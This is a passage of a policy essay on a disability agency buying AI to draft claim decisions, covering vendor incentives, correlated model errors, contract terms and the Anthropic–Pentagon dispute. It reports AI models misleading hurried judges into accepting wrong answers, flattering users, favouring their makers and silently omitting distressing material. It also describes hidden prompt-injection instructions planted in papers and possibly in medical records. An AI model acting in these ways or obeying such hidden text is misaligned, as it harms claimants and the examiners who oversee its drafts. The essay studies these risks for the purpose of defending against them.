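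The vendor mainly wants its contract renewed, and managers will probably judge the model partly by how often examiners accept its drafts, so the vendor has a reason to seek examiners' approval. If the vendor also trains the model on those acceptances, the model will learn to write drafts that examiners accept, and its drafts can become more convincing without becoming more correct.

In work presented in 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge a language model's answers. After standard training on human approval, the model was no better at the tasks, but its judges were more likely to accept wrong answers, by 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming. An examiner who approves a draft in ten minutes works under very similar conditions. No well-known study has tested whether a vendor's hope of contract renewal changes a model's decisions in government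 work.

Vendors respond to sales pressure when they choose what to show the public. Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of a model on a popular ranking site before its release. A company that can test many versions and publish only the best score is shopping for a rating, much as a bond issuer might, with the model in place of the bond and the score in place of the rating.

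Researchers have studied flattery of users much more than slants that serve other interests. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT because it praised users too readily. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. That year Myra Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' behavior about 50% more often. People also rated the flattering answers higher and were more willing to use the model again, so a vendor that removes flattery may lose customers.

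These tests mostly concerned personal advice and used models that vendors have since replaced. In a claims office, the user is the examiner. If the examiner's note says that a claimant "seemed evasive", a model inclined to agree with its user may give the claimant's account less weight. Nobody would recognize the model's draft as flattery, because it would look like a sensible reading of the evidence.

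There is also good evidence that models can favor their own makers. Steven Lehr, Mina Cikara and Mahzarin Banaji found in 2025 that several widely used models associated positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives far more than with those of competitors. The preference mostly disappeared when the researchers used the programming interface that business customers use, apparently because the models then could not identify which company had made them. Models told that a competitor had made them favored that competitor. The preference also appeared in more practical tasks, such as evaluating job candidates and proposals for security software.

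This kind of bias could matter even in disability claims, where the agency's decisions don't involve buying software. Walter Laurito and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models prefer text written by language models. The models chose products and scientific papers with AI-written descriptions more often than human judges did. A claimant who writes a statement without AI help might therefore do worse than one with the same illness who asks a chatbot to polish it.

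There is no well-known test of whether a model protects its vendor's legal position in decisions about individuals. Such bias is plausible, because companies hire workers to label disturbing material for AI training, and some later claim psychological injury. A vendor could be asked, through its model, for the first opinion on an injury that its own industry helped to cause.

Vendors may also want to please the government in power, which can be both a large customer and their regulator, and which sometimes makes open demands about tuning. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. This is evidence that political influence can reach a model's answers, but the testers worked for a rival government and had no comparable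 reason to look for flattery of Washington. No well-known test measures whether models become stricter with benefit claimants when a government announces that it wants to cut spending.

### The disability agency's conflict check

Before signing a contract, the agency can list who would gain from a slant and test whether the model's judgments favor any of them. For this it needs old files with known facts and the version of the model it intends to buy, accessed through the same connection that examiners will use. Testing the vendor's public chatbot instead could give a different result, as the work on self-preference shows.

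| Who might gain | The slant to look for | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The state's budget | Too many refusals | Add a sentence about overspending to the agency's instructions |
| The vendor, through renewal | Wrong drafts that examiners readily accept | Have senior examiners decide a sample without seeing the drafts, then compare |
| The vendor, through flattery | Agreement with the examiner's hints | Add a skeptical note to half the files and a sympathetic one to the rest, then swap them |
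| The vendor's products | Better results for statements its model has polished | Rewrite claimants' statements without changing any facts |
| The vendor's legal position | Less weight for injuries linked to AI work | Change only the employer's name and type of business |
| The government of the day | A shift after an election or a policy announcement | Run the same files again after every update |

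A language model may give different answers to the same file, so the agency should first run each file twice unchanged to measure this random variation. Suppose it does this for 1,000 files and the outcome differs in 10, with no tendency toward approval or refusal. It then adds the sentence about overspending, and 35 files move from approval to refusal while five move the other way. The net shift is 30 files in 1,000, or about 3,000 claims a year. At $12,000 each, that would save the state $36 million in the first year, so the official who runs the test should not report to the one who manages the budget.

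The agency should also record every change to the model's instructions, including who asked for it and how it affected refusals. Individual changes will often have sensible explanations, as the rating agency's adjustments may have had. Griffin and Tang found the problem by counting how many of those adjustments went in the same direction.

Two contract clauses would address the most direct incentives. One would forbid the vendor from training on whether examiners accept its drafts. The other would base any bonus only on how often the drafts match the decisions of the senior examiners who had not seen them, not on speed or savings. When vendors compete for the contract, the agency should score them against those same examiners' decisions. Scoring them against its past refusal rate would reward them for repeating any errors the agency already makes.

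## Estimating how many decisions would fail together

A rating agency with no conflict of interest could still have been badly wrong about CDOs. The safety of the AAA layers depended on how many mortgage bonds would fail at the same time, and the agencies' estimates were far too low. The disability agency similarly needs to estimate how many errors would happen together. A model that gets 5% of claims wrong does more harm if the agency's other checks miss the same claims, and more still if neighboring offices use the same model and their error rates rise in the same years.

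### Two bonds and the odds of losing both

The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) illustrated the difficulty using a pool of two bonds, each with a 50% chance of default. Suppose each bond pays $100 if it survives and nothing if it defaults, and investors buy two claims on the pool. The junior claim takes the first loss, so the senior claim collects its $100 as long as either bond pays. If the bonds default independently, there is a 25% chance that both default and the senior claim fails. If they always default together, that chance is 50%, and the senior claim is no safer than a single bond.

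The pool loses $100 on average either way. Between the two extremes, the senior claim's risk follows a formula:

chance that both fail = p² + correlation × p × (1 − p)

Here p is each bond's chance of default. The correlation is 0 for bonds that default independently and 1 for bonds that always default together.

Richard Gugliada, who had managed CDO ratings at Standard and Poor's, told Senate investigators that the agency had set its correlation at 0.3 for company bonds and 0.4 for mortgage securities. He said the crisis had shown that the mortgage figure should have been closer to 0.8 or 0.9. In the two-bond example, raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.85 increases the chance that the senior claim fails from 35% to 46%. For bonds with a 5% chance of default, the same change roughly doubles the chance of losing both, from about 2.2% to 4.3%. These figures are only a rough guide to the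 size of the mistake, because the agency's software used its correlations in a more complicated way. At least one outsider, a manager at the investment firm Aladdin Capital, raised a problem with how the software handled correlation in March 2006.

The mistake grew as the agencies moved from mortgage securities to CDOs. To estimate how likely a mortgage security was to default, they generally started from its existing grade rather than re-examining the home loans. That grade depended on the belief that house prices would not fall nationwide, so the CDO's grade depended on that belief too, as well as on the correlation between defaults.

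Suppose a CDO holds 100 middle layers from pools like the invented one described earlier, where a national fall in house prices has a one-in-twenty chance of happening and wipes out every middle layer. A top layer built to survive 20 failures then has a one-in-twenty chance of failing. An analyst who knew that each middle layer had a 5% chance of failing, but treated the failures as independent, would expect about five failures and put the top layer's chance of failing at less than one in ten million. An analyst who ruled out a national fall in prices would see no risk in the middle layers at all.

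### What became of the 2006 securities

The FCIC reported very different outcomes for the two kinds of security among those that Moody's had rated Aaa in 2006. A security counts as impaired once its holders have lost money or almost certainly will.

| Rated Aaa in 2006 | Later downgraded | Later impaired |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage securities | About 80% | Under 10% |
| CDOs | Over 90% | About 80% |

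The top layers of mortgage securities mostly kept paying through the worst housing slump in decades, because the layers below them absorbed the losses. CDOs were built from those lower layers, and pooling them did little to spread the risk. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, examined 534 CDOs sold between 2005 and 2007. On average, 70% of the contents were mortgage securities and another 19% were pieces of other CDOs that also depended on housing. About three quarters of the underlying mortgages were made in 2005 and 2006, just before house prices began to fall. Larry Cordell and colleagues later estimated that 727 CDOs worth $641 billion would lose $420 billion.

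### Why downgrades forced sales

Errors also spread because the deals were so alike. The agencies typically rated 70% to 85% of a layered security AAA, whatever the collateral. Benmelech and Dlugosz pointed out that issuers designed their CDOs using the agencies' models, so a mistake in a model affected every deal built with it. Second opinions did not protect buyers. Griffin and colleagues found that more than 80% of the layers had ratings from two or three agencies, but these nearly always agreed on AAA.

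The agencies downgraded securities in bulk. Moody's downgraded 36,346 layers in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA. Its average downgrade was between one and four notches from 1990 to 2006, but 5.6 notches in 2008. According to the Senate subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, Moody's and Standard and Poor's downgraded hundreds of mortgage securities within a few days in July 2007. On a single day in January 2008, Standard and Poor's downgraded or issued warnings on over 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs.

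A downgrade could force an owner of mortgage securities to sell them even if every homeowner was still paying the mortgage. Suppose a bank had $8 million of capital behind $500 million of AAA mortgage securities, the most the 2001 capital rule allowed. If the agencies cut those securities to BBB, the bank would need $40 million of capital. It could raise another $32 million or sell $400 million of the securities. A single bank selling in a calm market would get close to full price. But other banks owned similar securities and faced the same downgrades, so many had to sell at once to the few buyers left. If the bank sold the $400 million at 2% below face value, it would lose $8 million, all of its capital.

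### How much of the damage came from housing

Many people would say that the fall in house prices did the damage and the ratings mattered little, because homeowners who could not refinance would have defaulted whatever rating the bond had. The figures give this view some support. Over 90% of the Aaa mortgage securities from 2006 avoided impairment. CDOs accounted for 42% of the $520 billion of write-downs that the world's large financial institutions had announced by early 2009, and the rest came from company debt, mortgage securities held directly and other assets. The FCIC also noted that CDO arrangers such as Citigroup and Merrill Lynch, and insurers such as AIG, had trusted their own models and kept the layers they thought safest, so the agencies did not simply fool the banks.

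But the ratings, not housing, explain why so much of the loss fell on institutions that had set aside almost no capital for it, because the ratings determined how much capital they had to hold. The ratings also caused investors to sell at the same time, including mortgage securities that continued to pay. They contributed to the housing boom too, since CDOs bought up the middle layers of mortgage securities, which kept money flowing to risky borrowers. How much this loosened lending standards is disputed.

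On balance, falling house prices were probably the main cause of the large losses, and the shared ratings were a large part of why they hit so many firms at once. A public body that relies on AI should therefore ask how often the model will be wrong and, separately, who else will be wrong at the same time.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, after the farming practice of planting a single crop that one disease can destroy. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a sudden failure.

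Kleinberg and Raghavan model firms that hire from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with a shared algorithm or with its own, less accurate, judgment. One firm hires the top name on its list, and the next hires the best person left on its own list. If both use the algorithm, a strong candidate whom it underrates is low on both lists. If the firms judge separately, one of them may rank that candidate higher. Each firm does better for itself by choosing the algorithm, yet the firms together can end up with worse employees than if neither had used it. The model can produce this result under a wide range of standard assumptions, though not always.

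In 2022 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues coined the term outcome homogenization for the tendency of different systems to fail the same people. If two offices each wrongly refuse 5% of applicants, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly refuse 0.25% of applicants. If both wrongly refuse 2%, shared failures are eight times as common as chance would produce. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), the evidence from Bommasani and colleagues supports the idea that systems built from the same components, such as one underlying model, tend to exclude the same people.

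Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the danger is overstated. Suppose three people apply for two jobs at different firms. One will be left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm, and if the rankings are random, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being that person either way. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also found no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market.

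Hedden and Raghavan's argument depends on the number of jobs being fixed. They accept that if every firm hires anyone who scores above a set threshold, separate algorithms will leave fewer people rejected everywhere. Disability benefits work this way, because the statute sets a threshold and approving one claimant doesn't use up another's place. So the strongest part of their case does not apply to disability claims, though they could still be right that faults may be easier to find and fix when every decision comes from one algorithm.

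### How often different models make the same mistake

Buying a second model from another vendor to check the first works as a safeguard only if the two models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used published multiple-choice results to measure how often models make the same mistakes. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, including those from different companies.

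These percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they do not give the chance that both models will be wrong. A disability decision is either approval or refusal, so two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. The agency needs the correlation between the models' errors, which goes into the formula for the two bonds.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between errors in more recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers on 400 test items with known results. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across a larger group of leading models, the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and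 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models, so changing the vendor made almost no difference.

Hossain and colleagues turn correlations into an effective number of judges:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 carry about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

The numbers are quite different for other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three vendors' older models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 when Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made stock-trading calls, which left 1.03 effective voters out of three. That correlation is probably unusually high, because models that all recommend buying will all be right when the market rises and all be wrong when it falls. These figures can't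 replace a test on disability files, but none of these tests of leading models found errors that were close to independent.

### When more models do not help

The test closest to a claims office's work covers Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but no simple vote could identify which model was right.

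Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found much the same with 67 models from 21 developers, and compared the problem directly with CDOs. All 67 models were wrong together on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The kind of formula that analysts had used for CDOs, which starts from the correlation between each pair, predicted only 2.3%. With just 17 shared failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but Chen found a similar gap on programming tasks. There was no gap for groups of two models, and it widened as Chen added more.

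Correlations between pairs of bonds do not determine how often all of them default together. For example, three bonds might each default half the time. In one case, either exactly one bond defaults or all three do, and these four outcomes are equally likely. In another, either none defaults or exactly two do, again with four equally likely outcomes. In both cases any two bonds default together 25% of the time, so every pair looks independent. But all three default together 25% of the time in the first case and never in the second. An agency that plans to use several reviewing models therefore has to count how often all of them fail together.

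How often models fail together also depends on the form of the task. Chen gave the models 79 graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, and at least one model got each question right. When the options were removed, there were 10 questions that every model got wrong. A disability file is closer to a question without options, because the model has to work out which facts matter.

Some kinds of variety do help. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared how 38 models write by measuring how well two models' answers compress together. If the answers compress well, the models build their text in similar ways. Groups of five models chosen for their differences on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers under majority voting than equally capable groups, which is a modest gain.

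Variety can also reduce accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared few errors with small open-weight models, which anyone can download (the correlation was only 0.07). Adding five of the small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the combined group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of only GPT, Claude and Grok. The combined group did better on a different test, which was about the safety of answers. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, employers chose the best candidates when each used a recent, accurate model, even though these models shared more errors than randomly selected models did.

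### The disability agency's second model

Suppose the agency adds a model from another vendor, which reads each file and classifies the first model's recommendation as right or wrong. When the two disagree, an examiner rereads the file from the beginning. When they agree, the draft goes through the usual quick check. Each model is wrong on 5% of claims, or 5,000 a year.

If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. The formula for the two bonds gives the chance at other correlations, and Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a version that also works when the two models have different error rates:

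chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + correlation × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

| Reviewing model | Its error rate | Correlation | Both wrong, per 100,000 claims | Disagreements to reread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 5% | 0 | 250 | 9,500 |
| Typical leading model from another vendor | 5% | 0.42 | 2,250 | 5,510 |
| As alike as GPT, Claude and Grok | 5% | 0.56 | 2,910 | 4,180 |
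| Small open-weight model | 34% | 0.07 | 2,420 | 34,150 |

At the correlation measured for GPT, Claude and Grok, the second model would miss 2,910 of the first model's 5,000 errors, nearly twelve times as many as if their errors were independent. The small model's errors are almost unrelated to the first model's, but it was wrong 34% of the time in the tests by Hossain and colleagues. At that rate, it would miss nearly as many of the first model's errors and send a third of all files back to the examiners.

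These correlations come from judging the quality of written answers, so the correlation for disability claims could be higher or lower. One reason to expect a higher one is that the reviewing model sees the first model's recommendation and may follow it, whereas the models in these tests worked separately. The agency could reduce this risk by having the second model decide the claim without seeing the first model's recommendation.

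Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether choosing a reviewer from a different family of models is enough. Among 15 open-weight models, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 under one method of reading the models' judgments. But the rate at which both models accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and under another method that rate rose slightly. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a buyer would learn much more from testing particular pairs than from checking that the vendors differ.

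Adding more reviewing models might not help the claimants who most need it. Chen's simplest model of shared failure divides cases into a few that every model gets wrong and a remainder on which errors are independent. An error rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.56 would be consistent with both models always failing on about 2,860 claims a year and making independent errors on the rest. In that case, even a tenth reviewing model would get those 2,860 claims wrong. The claimants affected might have a particular kind of illness, so the agency should count shared errors separately for each main type of claim.

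To measure the correlation on its own files, the agency could have the panel of senior examiners decide 500 past claims without seeing either model's answer. At two hours a file, this would take 1,000 hours. If the errors were independent, the panel should find one or two claims on which both models were wrong. At a correlation of 0.56, it should find about 15. The panel would need to decide all 500 claims. If it reviewed only the disagreements, it would never find a shared error, and the agency might mistake the low number of disagreements for a sign of quality.

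Gorbett and colleagues describe a partial check that needs no panel. The agency would ask each model, in separate sessions, whether a file shows that the claimant meets the legal test and whether it shows that the claimant does not. If a model says yes to both, one of its answers must be wrong. If both models do so on the same file, they share an error, whatever the right answer is. In the tests, this method caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in models' written answers. It cannot catch errors where both models consistently choose the wrong side, which are the errors an examiner is most likely to sign.

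### Ten agencies with one vendor

The same reasoning applies across agencies. Suppose ten state agencies each decide 100,000 claims a year. A vendor's model is normally wrong on 4% of claims, but one year in ten a bad update raises the error rate to 14%. The average error rate is 5%. The ten agencies could all buy from one vendor, or each could use a different one.

| | One shared vendor | Ten vendors, independent bad years | Ten vendors, partly shared bad years |
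|---|---|---|---|
| Average wrong decisions a year | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Wrong decisions if all ten have a bad year | 140,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |
| How often all ten have a bad year | Once in 10 years | Once in 10 billion years | About once in 22 years |
| How often four or more have a bad year | Once in 10 years | About once in 78 years | About once in 22 years |

With ten independent vendors, the agencies would usually make 60,000 or 70,000 wrong decisions in the worst year of a decade. With one vendor, they should expect a year with 140,000. The average is the same in both cases, as it was for the two bonds.

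The last column assumes that the vendors' bad years have a correlation of 0.42, the figure Hossain and colleagues found for errors on individual questions. This assumption is a guess, because no well-known study has measured whether different vendors' updates go wrong in the same year. If it is roughly right, ten vendors are safer than one, but much less safe than they look. Adding more vendors would not solve the problem. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that, for groups of models, the variation in the group's average cannot fall below a level set by the correlation, however large the group becomes.

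Making 140,000 errors in one year is worse than making the same number over several years, because the agencies have a fixed number of people to correct them. An examiner takes 24 minutes to decide a claim with the model's help but two hours to reread a file properly, so rechecking one bad year's claims would occupy an agency's whole staff for five years. If only one agency had the problem, it might borrow examiners from the others, but if all ten had it, none would have examiners to spare. Banks that had to sell mortgage securities in 2007 had a similar difficulty because other banks were selling too.

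Separate vendors also make a fault easier to notice. If one agency's refusals jump while its neighbors' stay level, someone will probably ask why. With one vendor, refusals at all ten agencies would jump together, and officials could easily attribute the rise to the economy or a change in who applies. Hedden and Raghavan are right that a shared fault takes only one repair, but the vendor can't repair it until someone finds it.

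Variety wouldn't justify the disability agency choosing a much less accurate model. If the model most other states use is wrong on 5% of claims and the alternative on 7%, the alternative would make 2,000 more errors a year on the agency's claims, to protect against a bad year that may be rare. It would be reasonable to accept a small loss of accuracy, perhaps half a percentage point, and having a second supplier would also make it easier for the agency to switch. State officials could agree together on the most accuracy an agency should give up, because an agency choosing alone has little reason to count errors in other states.

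The ten agencies would first need to know which models they are using. Many companies sell products built on another company's model, so ten contracts with ten vendors could all depend on one or two models. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described any connection. Each agency should require its vendor to name the underlying model, and the ten should run the same few hundred test files through all their systems and compare the mistakes.

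## Writing the model's objectives into the contract

Even if an agency knows which model it has bought, the vendor may be able to change that model later. The disability agency's tests for slant and shared errors apply only to the version it tested. But unlike the bank regulators of 2001, the agency is a paying customer, so it can try to specify in the contract what the model should do and when it may change.

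### What a contract can reach

The agency has most control over its own application and least over the model's training.

| Layer | What the agency can specify | What it has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Which version it buys, and how that version must perform on the agency's files | The vendor's choice of data, judges and guidelines |
| Vendor's firm rules | A list of refusals to expect, and notice of new ones | The rules themselves |
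| Vendor's standing instructions | A copy, and notice of any change | The parts the vendor needs for security |
| The agency's own instructions | The legal test, the format, the evidence to consider | The limits in the vendor's rules |
| Defaults | A replacement for any default it notices | The defaults it does not notice |

Large customers can get special models. Since March 2025 Anthropic has supplied national security users with models called Claude Gov, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, these safeguards only record risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

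In 2025, the commercial version of Anthropic's model refused some prompts from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to adapt the model to the CDC's work. A state that pays $2 million a year probably can't get a specially trained model, but it can check for such refusals before it signs a contract.

### Changes that customers did not ask for

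In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its model flatter users. It gave them little warning because it expected the changes to be subtle. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which the company published the next month, reports that its standard tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout ended. Advance notice would not have told customers about the flattery, because OpenAI had no test for it before release. A public body therefore needs the right to test an update on its own files before the update takes effect.

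Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, failed for a different reason. On May 14, 2025, it began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's standing instructions without authorization at about 3:15 that morning, bypassing its review process. The company promised to publish the instructions and to stop employees from changing them without review. A duty to notify customers of changes would probably not have helped, since a person who evades the vendor's own review won't notify its customers either.

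On July 8 Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed an update to the code that feeds text to the bot, which ran for 16 hours and made Grok echo extremist posts. The language model had not changed. By then xAI was publishing Grok's instructions, and readers had already noticed a new line telling it not to shy away from well-supported politically incorrect claims. Publishing the instructions helped outsiders work out what had gone wrong but did not prevent the failure.

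In the same month, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. xAI said this happened because the model identified xAI as its maker and aimed to match the company's views. The company added an instruction to stop this. Nobody had written down the objective of matching the company's views, so disclosing the standing instructions could not have revealed it.

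### What each term costs

A published statement of the model's objectives is the easiest term to get, because the large vendors already publish one. It is also weak, because the vendor writes one statement for all its customers, and OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow its own. The agency could attach the current edition to the contract and treat a serious departure from it as a defect, though vendors will probably offer to fix departures rather than guarantee there will be none. A single page stating the agency's objectives for disability claims would be more useful, because anyone could compare it with the statute.

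Freezing a version gives the agency the most protection. OpenAI sells business customers dated versions that stay the same, and the update that made ChatGPT flatter users did not affect them. But a frozen version keeps its faults, and the provider eventually retires it. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. In early 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users about two weeks' notice before removing GPT-4o, though it kept the model available through its API at that point.

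The agency would also miss security fixes. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions, some in white text, telling AI reviewers to praise them. A claimant or a clinic could hide a similar line in a medical record. Vendors train newer models to resist such tricks, but an agency using an old model would not get that protection. Keeping some defenses outside the model would partly solve this. For example, the vendor can make weekly updates to a filter that scans files for hidden text without affecting how the model weighs evidence. If the weakness is in the model itself, the agency has to choose between keeping a model with a known flaw and switching to one it has not tested.

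The agency can work out how long its review of each update should take. Suppose the frozen version is wrong on 5% of claims and a typical update would cut that to 4%. The agency decides about 8,300 claims a month, so delaying a good update by a month for review causes about 83 avoidable errors. A bad update that raises the error rate to 14%, and runs for a month before anyone notices, causes about 750 extra errors. A month's review therefore prevents more errors than it causes only if more than one update in ten is bad. For a two-week review, the threshold is about one in nineteen.

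Vendors object to disclosing standing instructions because attackers and competitors could study them. Giving the agency a confidential copy would meet most of that objection, but claimants still couldn't see the instructions. The agency could agree to keep the security parts secret and insist on publishing anything that affects how the model weighs evidence. After Grok's failure in July, the agency should also ask for every piece of text that the vendor's code adds to what the model reads.

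Vendors generally grant the agency the right to set rules for the task, and it costs little. The agency is then responsible for the rules it writes. If it instructs the model to prefer the most recent medical report, and that report is often the least thorough, the agency can't blame the vendor for the results.

A list of refusals takes the most preparation. Disability files describe suicide attempts, drug use, sexual abuse and violence, which vendors train models to handle carefully. A model might decline to draft such a decision, which an examiner would notice. It might also write a draft that leaves out the worst passages, and an examiner in a hurry would miss the omission. Before signing, the agency could run a few hundred of its most distressing files through the model and record what happens. It would have to repeat this for every new version.

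### What procurement rules require

US federal rules cover several of these terms and, though they don't bind a state, they influence what vendors are used to offering. The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tells agencies to bar vendors from training public models on nonpublic government data without explicit consent. It also says agencies should ask for notice before a vendor adds new AI features, which arguably leaves a vendor free to retune an existing feature without telling anyone. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems.

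In July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which limits federal agencies to language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers may not deliberately build "partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The budget office's guidance, which followed in December, requires an agency to obtain at least the vendor's acceptable use policy, documentation of the model, guidance for users and a way for them to report bad answers. The agency can ask for more, including standing instructions, but should not demand sensitive technical data such as the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. This is a sensible list for a state to copy, even if it disagrees with the order.

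The General Services Administration, which runs the government's central purchasing catalogue, went further in a draft clause in March 2026. The clause would have required vendors to license their systems for any lawful government purpose and barred the systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. Industry groups objected, and the administration extended the comment period. Under such a clause, an agency would not need a list of the requests a system refuses, but the vendor could no longer decline a use it thought unsafe.

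In 2025, a group of public buyers updated the EU's model contractual clauses for buying AI. Under these clauses, the buyer writes the system's intended purpose into an annex, and the supplier must help explain individual decisions and submit to audits. The clauses are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act classifies software used to judge eligibility for public benefits as high-risk and calls for a new assessment when a supplier substantially modifies it.

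### When the state bends the objectives

All of these terms protect a public body from its vendor, but claimants may also need protection from the public body. A manager under pressure to save money can add one sentence to the agency's instructions, telling the model to be cautious about pain that no scan confirms. No legislator has voted on that sentence, and no claimant will see it. In the old system, the manager would have had to give the same instruction to hundreds of examiners, some of whom would have objected or called a reporter.

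The federal neutrality order shows how a government can do this on a larger scale. Its principle that vendors should not hide political judgments in a model is good. But the order names one set of ideas, diversity, equity and inclusion, as the dogma to keep out, and its examples include unconscious bias and systemic racism. Medical researchers have found that doctors often undertreat pain in Black patients. A model trained to steer away from that subject might take a sparse record of a Black patient's pain to mean that the patient had little pain. No well-known study has tested whether this happens, but if it did, a state could buy such a model without knowing, because vendors usually sell much the same model to everyone.

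### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

The hardest test so far of who sets a model's limits came from the military. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under a usage policy that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had to trust the Pentagon to follow the policy, since it could neither see nor block what the Pentagon did with the model. The Pentagon did not treat the two limits as a risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

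That fall the Pentagon wanted Claude on a new platform and asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. In emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy that ordered "any lawful use" wording into all the department's AI contracts. The strategy also called for models "free from usage policy constraints", as quoted in *When the Court Said Orwellian*.

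On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The Pentagon was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger or indispensable. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military.

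Michael gave the written reasons for the designation in a four-page memo on March 2. He argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

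Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes (Anthropic, 2026). Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in San Francisco blocked the government's measures on March 26. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court with sole authority over the other statute, declined on April 8 to pause the designation made under it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. The final rulings also had opposite outcomes.

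| | Trial court in California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 2010 statute on military computer systems | 2018 statute on federal supply chains |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against public criticism | The exclusion followed from refusing a contract term |
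| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | Urgency justified giving it one afterwards |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

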